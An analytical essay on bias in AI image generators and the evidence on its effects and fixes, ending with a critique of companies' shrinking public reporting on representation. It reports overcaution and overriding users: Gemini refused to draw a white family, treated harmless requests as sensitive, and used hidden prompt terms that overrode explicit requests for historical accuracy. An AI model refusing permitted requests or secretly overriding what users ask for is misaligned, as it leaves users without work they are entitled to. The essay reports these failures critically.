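Allan and colleagues conclude that advice against stereotypes is less persuasive than advice that follows them. In their second experiment, participants' choices reflected 46% of the lean in stereotyped advice but only 29% of the lean in advice that went the other way. However, participants already leaned toward the stereotypes, which raises the first figure and lowers the second. If their own lean accounted for 8.5 points and both kinds of advice moved them by 37.5 points, the results would be 46% and 29%. The two kinds of advice may therefore have been equally persuasive.

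The advice also stayed on the screen while people chose, so they could have followed it without changing their beliefs. In the test with financial managers, the generated pictures were no longer on the screen when people chose. Allan's team built the stereotypes into the descriptions, so the experiments show how biased text can affect readers, but not how often GPT-3.5 produces it.

### Whether people notice

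Viewers might discount a picture if they recognise that it is skewed. Messingschlager and Appel showed 495 people pictures described as the work of either an AI or a human. When the pictures showed college students, participants saw less bias in them if they believed an AI had made them. When the pictures showed older people, the AI label did not reduce the bias participants saw, and they reported more moral outrage if they believed an AI had made the pictures.

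People's trust in AI therefore seems to depend on whom it depicts. Preliminary findings from the same researchers' bidt-funded project suggest that people generally consider AI fairer than human creators of text and images, but also think it sensible to check AI content more carefully. It is unclear which of these opinions guides people when they scroll past a picture.

The outrage is surprising given earlier work. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Outrage than Human Discrimination* argues that people forgive machines more readily than humans because machines seem to have no motive for prejudice. That paper studied discrimination, not pictures, so the two findings may not conflict.

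People can also misjudge how much a biased system has influenced them. In another experiment by Glickman and Sharot, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm they worked with overestimated the share by 25 points on average. After practice with it, the estimates participants gave before seeing its answer rose by about 2 points. Participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the researchers measured equal influence from both.

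### How the people depicted react

For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users about pictures of people like themselves. Each saw 50 pictures for each of two prompts, such as "person from Egypt" and "woman from Egypt".

An Egyptian woman said her country was "a lot more than sands, pyramids and sphinxes". A Canadian man of Asian descent found nobody he identified with among the tall, bearded white men in an image model's pictures, and called it "pretty sad". Three nonbinary people objected that the model drew nonbinary people as altered women, which one of them called "women-lite". A software comparison supported their objection, rating the pictures of nonbinary people much closer to the model's pictures of women than to those of men.

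A Venezuelan woman reacted most strongly. The software had blacked out eight of the 50 pictures of "woman from Venezuela" that its filter flagged as too sexual, and others showed women with few or no clothes. She told the interviewers she was "too mad to talk" and needed a few minutes before she could continue.

Some interviewees were more forgiving. An Indian man from a city said it made sense for most of the pictures to show rural life, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he still expected one or two pictures of someone like him. A Bangladeshi woman found the pictures of women from her country fairly accurate, but none showed anyone from her Indigenous community. "We're small but we're there," she said. As with the pictures of Australian mothers, a small group's absence from so few images doesn't prove that the model was skewed.

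The same researchers asked 133 other people to choose 20 of 50 pictures of "a person" and rank them by how well they matched their expectations. The picture people most often placed near the top was only 40th of the 50 in similarity to the rest of the set, so the model's typical person evidently differed from the one they expected.

The interviews are good evidence that such pictures can anger and sadden the people they supposedly show. The interviews can't establish whether these reactions last or, with only one or two people interviewed from each country, how common they are. The interviewers also asked people whether they saw themselves in the pictures, a question few users would otherwise consider. Elhosary cites separate research in which exoticised pictures of India harmed Indians' perceptions of themselves and their cultural identity.

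### Tourism, investment and hiring

None of these experiments measured actual purchases, investments or job offers. Choosing the face most likely to belong to a financial manager is quite different from hiring one, because an employer also sees a CV, holds an interview and usually has to justify the choice to colleagues. There appears to be no field evidence linking biased AI output to lost visitors, bad investments or rejected applicants.

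The hikers in Peru lost money and put themselves at risk because of an invented place, not a biased portrayal. Lee and colleagues measured how summaries change investment verdicts, but they mainly used language models as readers. Researchers could fairly easily repeat the test with people by giving half of a group of investors the full transcript of an earnings call and the other half a summary, then comparing what they would buy.

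Tourism would be harder to study because many things affect where people travel. A booking site could randomly show some customers generated pictures of a town and others photographs, then compare the number of bookings from each group. This would measure the effect of the pictures, but not of everything else customers had seen or read about the town.

### Why the effects might fade

The experiments are short and unusually intense. Few people ever see 300 pictures of financial managers in two and a half minutes, and most would see many other things before they next had to judge a manager. Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish how long the effect lasts.

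In their own data, one bias faded. People judging whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy on average leaned slightly towards "sad" at first, but this lean disappeared with practice when they worked alone.

People also saw skewed pictures before image generators were common. The Google images that Guilbeault's team collected in August 2020 averaged the equivalent of 57.5% men across 685 occupations, compared with 54% in US workforce statistics. *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases (2024)* reports that non-inclusive content also dominates popular culture. In the financial manager experiment, before participants had seen any generated pictures, they chose white men about twice as often as an even split would give.

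If generated pictures replace other pictures, their effect depends on whether they are more skewed than the ones they replace. AlDahoul and colleagues compared 10,000 pictures of "a person" from Stable Diffusion XL with a sample of the LAION web pictures used to train such models. The people in the generated pictures were 65% male, compared with about half in the LAION sample, and 47% white, compared with 63%. Replacing the LAION pictures with the generated ones would make the skew worse for women but, in this respect, better for people who aren't white.

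### Scale and feedback

The usual reply is that even a small, brief effect matters if enough people experience it. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate of 15 billion AI-generated images online, and OpenAI's tools alone now produce 4 billion a week. Ria Kalluri of Stanford University said that AI can produce text and images "at a pace like never before" in an interview with Science News Explores, which warned that a flood of biased pictures could be extremely hard to overcome.

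The figures for output are solid enough, but they don't measure how many people see each picture. Many generated images probably reach only the person who asked for them. A brief effect does the most harm if someone sees the pictures shortly before making a decision. It would be worrying, for example, if a recruiter reviewed applications right after reading a presentation full of generated images of white male managers, but none of these studies tested this.

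There is better evidence that repeated exposure can build up a bias. Glickman and Sharot trained an algorithm on 5,000 human judgements of whether sets of faces looked sad or happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder than average, but people had called 53% of all the sets sad. The algorithm called 65% of new sets sad. Another 50 people then did the task, and saw the algorithm's answer after each of their own. Their first answers were "sad" 50% of the time before they worked with the algorithm and 61% of the time by the last of six rounds. People who saw other people's answers instead showed no significant change.

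The algorithm's amplification depended on how consistent its training labels were.

| Labels used for training | "Sad" in the training labels | "Sad" in the algorithm's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, with a few switched to "sad" | 53% | 53% |
| People's own judgements | 53% | 65% |
| Random labels with a slight lean towards "sad" | 53% | 100% |

The algorithm could learn from the faces when the labels depended on them, but when the labels were random, the best it could do was always answer "sad". By analogy, feedback might widen a skew most where the prompt leaves the answer open, such as the sex of "a doctor", and least where there is something definite to learn, such as the shape of a famous building.

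A similar loop could form through training data, as people publish generated pictures and developers collect them from the web to train the next model. Parts of this are well supported. The balance of men and women in training pictures predicts much of the balance in a model's output, and sites such as Adobe Stock have offered generated pictures alongside photographs. But Glickman and Sharot tested only one round of their loop, using a small classifier rather than an image generator. They didn't train a second algorithm on the judgements of people influenced by the first. Developers could also filter out generated pictures if they can recognise them. And not every skew would necessarily grow, since Stable Diffusion XL drew a smaller share of white people than appeared in the sample of web pictures.

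## Attempts to correct the portrayal of people and places

Developers have tried to correct skewed pictures by changing the training data, the model and the prompt, and users have tried writing more detailed requests. Most of the evidence on these corrections comes from models that companies have since replaced, and several of the corrections caused new problems.

### Filtering and reweighting the training data

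One early skew was a side effect of safety filtering. OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it had collected to train DALL·E 2, which was released in 2022. To check the filters, it trained two copies of an earlier model, GLIDE, one on the full collection and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full collection produced more images of men than of women, while the copy trained on the filtered set produced almost only men.

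OpenAI then counted words in the captions. Filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. (A later sentence in the same account swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) OpenAI suggested that the original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filtering software may itself have been biased.

Those percentages seem too small to explain the results for chief executives. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses after filtering. Perhaps the filters removed many more women from some kinds of picture than from others, or the model exaggerated a small imbalance.

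To correct the imbalance caused by filtering, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more weight during training. It gives the example of a collection that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, twice as many cats as dogs remain. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

No one could do this by hand for every subject, so OpenAI trained a classifier to estimate the probability, p, that a picture came from the full collection rather than the filtered one. Each picture's weight was p ÷ (1 − p), so a picture with a p of 0.8 got a weight of 4. The weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" each to within about 1% of their original levels, and the retrained model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

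Reweighting corrected only the bias that filtering had introduced. The unfiltered model already tended to depict chief executives as men, a problem OpenAI considered harder and did not address. For its next model, it loosened the filters instead. According to OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, though later checks presumably had to block more sexual images.

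### Collecting new pictures with communities

A developer could also use weights to move a collection towards a chosen balance, but that only repeats existing pictures without adding new scenes. In the English-language collections that Basu and colleagues examined, 3.8% of the captions that named a place referred to Africa. Raising that to Africa's share of the world's population would mean counting each picture with such a caption about six times.

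Someone has to take new photographs of what the collection lacks, such as the limestone halls in Blacksburg. The GeoDE collection of contributed photographs shows that this is feasible for ordinary objects, although the GeoDiv researchers used it only for comparison and didn't train a model on it. Kim and the *Silicon gaze* team both recommend gathering local material, but they didn't train a model on it either. The best evidence that local material helps comes from text, where Chinese news reports removed most of ChatGPT's excess optimism about Chinese companies.

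Captions for pictures of disabled people would need particular care. A model learns little about hearing aids from a photograph of a woman using one if the caption only reads "my sister". Contributors would have to agree to have their disability named in a dataset, and some would reasonably refuse. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities have a further reason for caution, because they have rules about who may use their designs. A developer that collected pictures of those designs without permission might make its model's output more accurate but still wrong the people shown.

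### Tuning the model on a balanced set

Tuning an existing model takes far fewer pictures than training one from scratch. In *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023), researchers used software to sort pictures by apparent skin tone, then tuned separate copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on pictures of people with light, medium or dark skin tones and on combinations of these groups.

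Tuning on an even mix of skin tones worked best. It raised the study's fairness score from 0.02 to 0.66 for medium skin tones and from 0.22 to 0.85 for dark ones. Tuning on dark skin tones alone produced many more dark-skinned people but fewer with light or medium skin. The method evidently moves a model towards whatever mix its trainers choose, whether or not that mix is balanced.

The 2023 result comes from an old, open model, and outsiders can't repeat it on ChatGPT or Gemini because they can't retrain those systems. Tuning also gives every user the same mix. A developer that wanted different balances for Kenya and Finland would have to tune the model twice or control the mix some other way.

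### Setting a target and counting

Two recent methods use prompts to control the mix of groups in generated pictures, without changing the model. In *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026), the user or developer sets a target share for each group. The software multiplies each share by the number of pictures wanted, rounds to a whole number, and sends the image model that many prompts naming the group. It then measures the skin tones in the results.

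A quota removes the chance variation between sets of pictures. Without one, a model that drew women as 20% of software developers would produce no women in 41% of sets of four. The quota would round 20% of four, which is 0.8, up to one, so every set would include a woman. Rounding would raise women's share of the pictures to 25%, but few users would object to that.

The final measurement is the least reliable step, but it is necessary because an image model may not draw what the prompt specifies. The usual measure, the individual typology angle, is the arctangent of (L − 50) ÷ b, where L is the lightness of the skin and b is its yellowness. A face with L at 65 and b at 15 scores 45 degrees, which counts as light. If the model draws the same face in a dimmer room and L falls to 57, the score drops to 25 degrees, which counts as tan. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), an audit of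 two commercial image models, warns that lighting can distort such measurements. *Who Defines Fairness?* reports consistent results on a second skin-tone scale, which rules out the first scale's categories as the cause of the results but does not rule out lighting.

*DebiasPI* (2025) prompts a model repeatedly and keeps count of the attributes chosen so far. Given nine racial categories and 50 pictures, it produced five or six of each, the most even split possible. However, although the races were balanced, the skin tones were all medium brown. Very few of the people looked over 65. Two age-estimating programs disagreed about roughly 40% of the people, with one placing them between 19 and 34 and the other under 19.

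A quota can guarantee variety only in the characteristics that someone thought to count. Its advantage is that whoever sets the target has to write it down, so others can dispute it.

### Hidden diversity terms

Companies had been altering prompts since 2022 to change the mix of people in generated images, without showing users the altered prompt or the intended mix. In July of that year, OpenAI announced a technique for requests that described a person without giving race or gender, such as "firefighter". It said the results would "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world’s population", as quoted in Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*. The system added words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to the prompt without showing the user, according to Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate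 images* (2024).

There is a reasonable case for adding words to prompts to vary the people shown. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* argued that a chatbot often doesn't know who is using it or whom they expect to see, so offering a range makes it more likely that one picture will suit. The added words also compensate for skewed training data without the expense of retraining. But the software has to detect when the words don't fit the request, and early versions of OpenAI's technique produced some awkward pictures. Ars Technica suggests that these drew little attention because OpenAI was then a small company.

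### The Gemini episode

In early February 2024, Google gave its Gemini chatbot the ability to generate images of people, using the image model Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were posting pictures of Black founding fathers and a female pope, and complaining that requests for straight couples had produced gay ones, as described in Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024). A request for a German soldier of 1943 produced soldiers of several races. Asking explicitly for accuracy did not help one user, who requested "a historically accurate depiction of a medieval British king" and still got implausible kings.

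Gemini also refused some requests. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* reports that Gemini declined to draw a white family, saying it couldn't specify ethnicity or race, then drew a Black family when asked.

On Wednesday 21 February Google admitted that the feature was "missing the mark". It temporarily stopped the feature from generating pictures of people on Thursday, and Raghavan published his explanation on Friday. He said that the tuning had added a range of people where a range did not belong, and that the model had become much more cautious over time than Google intended, so it treated harmless requests as sensitive. He wrote that Google had not wanted the model to refuse to depict any group. Platformer had also guessed that the refusals were a bug and not a policy.

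Raghavan did not mention hidden terms being added to prompts. Ars Technica thought that Gemini was adding words such as "South Asian", partly because a user claimed to have persuaded the chatbot to describe the process. Maginative reports that Peter Gostev, an AI expert, had seen ethnicities added to rewritten prompts two weeks earlier. The chatbot's description may have been invented, but taken together with Gostev's observation and the pictures, it makes hidden terms the most likely explanation.

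Gemini began generating pictures of people again later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying customers writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credited technical improvements, better test sets and more adversarial testing. It ruled out pictures of children and photorealistic pictures of identifiable people. It didn't say whether Gemini still added anything to prompts.

Figures in *Imagen 3* (2024) show that Google still aimed for variety in generated images of people. The images came from generic requests for people, and software judged how each person looked.

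| | Imagen 2 | Imagen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 67% | 63% |
| Lightest skin tones (1–3 on a ten-point scale) | 69% | 64% |
| Darkest skin tones (7–10) | 9% | 18% |
| Younger people (up to about 30) | 56% | 58% |
| Prompts whose pictures all showed one sex | 50% | 15% |

The last row changed the most. Men's overall share stayed almost the same, but a user who asked for several pictures was much more likely to see both men and women.

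### What the episode means for the accuracy-first view

Gemini's failure supports much of what the accuracy-first critics argue. Google's correction overrode clear requests, including one that asked for historical accuracy, and users could not see or decline it. People outside the political right also objected. Ars Technica cites The Verge's point that some of the pictures were "essentially erasing the history of race and gender discrimination". For example, a picture of a diverse bench of eighteenth-century judges would hide the fact that most people were barred from becoming judges.

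There is much weaker evidence for the critics' broader claim that engineering for diversity makes output worse in general. In March 2025 OpenAI compared DALL·E 3 with its replacement, 4o image generation, on prompts with a definite answer, such as "The founding fathers". DALL·E 3 drew the expected kind of people 92% of the time and the newer model 97%. On open prompts, the newer model's pictures were also more varied by sex, race and skin tone. These results suggest that greater variety does not always reduce accuracy.

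This evidence is only moderately strong because OpenAI designed and ran the test and didn't publish the number of prompts. The models also differ in many ways, so a more capable one could have improved on both counts even if its diversity training made it slightly less accurate. A cleaner test would compare one system with the correction on and off for open, historical and explicit requests. Until someone publishes one, the fairest reading is that the critics are right about requests that have a correct answer but have not shown that variety does harm when the request is just "a doctor".

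Brookings (2024) observed that corrections had by then failed in two ways, leaving diversity out of some pictures and adding it to others where it was inappropriate.

### Whether more detailed prompts help

Users can avoid a biased default by specifying what they want. Elhosary tested this on DALL·E 3 with 230 counter-prompts, each written in response to a bias in earlier pictures. Correcting a bias could take several prompts. In the series on poverty, the earlier pictures showed distressed Black men. "Poor Western person" produced distressed Western men instead, and "poor resilient Western person" still produced only men. "Poor Western happy woman" produced absurdly cheerful women. "Poor Western resilient woman" finally produced a picture that Elhosary considered balanced.

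Detailed prompts worked best. "Shopper" usually produced Western men in malls, and adding "African" moved the scene to a traditional rural shopping street. The most accurate result came from "Frustrated Middle Eastern shoppers in casual attire looking at empty shelves in a supermarket". The words "in casual attire" kept out the traditional dress that DALL·E 3 otherwise tended to add. Naming a supermarket also replaced the default setting with a modern one, which is the best evidence that prompts can correct the portrayal of places.

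Asking the model to "ensure diversity and inclusion" made the people in a food line more diverse, but the variety was sometimes superficial. An image of evacuees from a bombing then showed two Western-looking people among Africans, and some pictures conveyed diversity through traditional African clothing. Positive words such as "resilient" made refugees look determined instead of helpless, but such words could also introduce a new bias. Adding "hopeful", for example, lightened a poor family's skin.

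Removing things from images was the hardest correction to make. Elhosary needed several attempts to remove the red-and-white keffiyeh, a headscarf, from pictures of Arab protesters. Repeated requests for a scene of hostages with no guns still produced a gun, though it pointed downwards. Kamath and colleagues' work on negation would suggest that captions rarely mention what a picture lacks, so a model may learn little about the word "without".

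Across all 1,200 pictures, including those from the original prompts, about a third fully matched the request, 53% matched partly and 15% did not match at all. Elhosary did not compare the counter-prompts statistically with the neutral ones, so there is no success rate for any of the strategies. Newer models follow instructions more closely, so detailed prompts probably work better now, but the user still has to notice a problem, such as a picture of four businessmen who are all white, before trying to correct it.

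### What companies report

The figures OpenAI published with its March 2025 model are the most detailed public data on representation in a commercial image product. This table covers requests for an image of one person that did not state the person's sex or race.

| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 86% | 79% |
| White people | 90% | 67% |
| Black people | 0% | 19% |
| East Asian people | 7% | 2% |
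| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Very dark skin | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts that gave both men and women in 20 tries | 35% | 46% |

OpenAI concluded that the new model was less biased on every metric, and most of the changes support this. The exception is East Asian people, whose share fell from 7% to 2%, although their region has about a fifth of the world's population. Their share also fell in pictures of groups, from 13% to 4%.

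The last row is more informative than the first. If every prompt had produced 21% women, fewer than 1% of prompts would have given 20 pictures of one sex, but 54% did. The model had mostly learned to produce men for some prompts and women for others, which an overall percentage doesn't show.

The DALL·E 3 column is also relevant to hidden terms. Ars Technica reported in 2024 that OpenAI's instructions for DALL·E 3 deliberately included diversity, yet 90% of the people in the model's images were white. Either the instructions had little effect on the images these prompts produced, or OpenAI had dropped them by the time of the test.

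OpenAI promised further work, including adding more diverse examples to the tuning data, and named two measures it would use to track progress. Its eventual aim was to match the people portrayed in response to open-ended requests to the user's location.

OpenAI's cards for two later products, ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) and ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026), have no section on representation and no figures on sex, race, skin tone or historical accuracy. Both cover the blocking of prohibited pictures in detail. OpenAI may still run the tests privately, but the public can't tell whether the promised tuning happened or whether the 79% figure has changed.

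Google's reporting changed in the same way. It published the Imagen 3 figures in 2024, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) contain no such figures. Both cards recommend the models for "historically accurate scenes", but neither reports testing whether the people in such scenes are portrayed accurately. The 2026 card refers readers to the underlying language model for more on safety, but the five automated safety results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* cover matters such as policy violations and needless refusals, not who appears in pictures.

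Outside audits can replace some of this. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* examined sex and skin tone in Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and GPT Image 1.5, but Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

### Variety and fidelity together

A successful correction makes the output for open-ended requests more varied without changing the output for specific ones, so a test has to measure both. Of these remedies, only the package of changes in OpenAI's March 2025 model has figures for both. The results were good, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell which change produced them.

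Quotas look promising because they can be skipped when a request already specifies who should appear. They added variety in a small experiment, but the skin tones were uniform, so equal numbers from each group can still produce a narrow range of people. Reweighting and balanced tuning changed the mix of people shown by older models, but the published caption counts and skin-tone scores don't measure whether the pictures still matched specific requests. Hidden terms added to Gemini prompts clearly made some pictures match requests less well. Detailed prompts are the safest way to get pictures that match a request, since the user decides what to show, but they don't change the default for everyone else.

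Places have had much less attention than people. The representation figures from OpenAI and Google cover sex, age, race and skin tone, so they would not detect an image that wrongly shows Kampala as a city of huts. The companies now offer web search as a way to draw real places accurately. An outside team could test that claim cheaply by requesting images of the same small towns with search on and off, then showing them to residents. Only the companies can try tuning and reweighting on ChatGPT Images 2.5 or Gemini, and they have stopped publishing the figures that would show the result.
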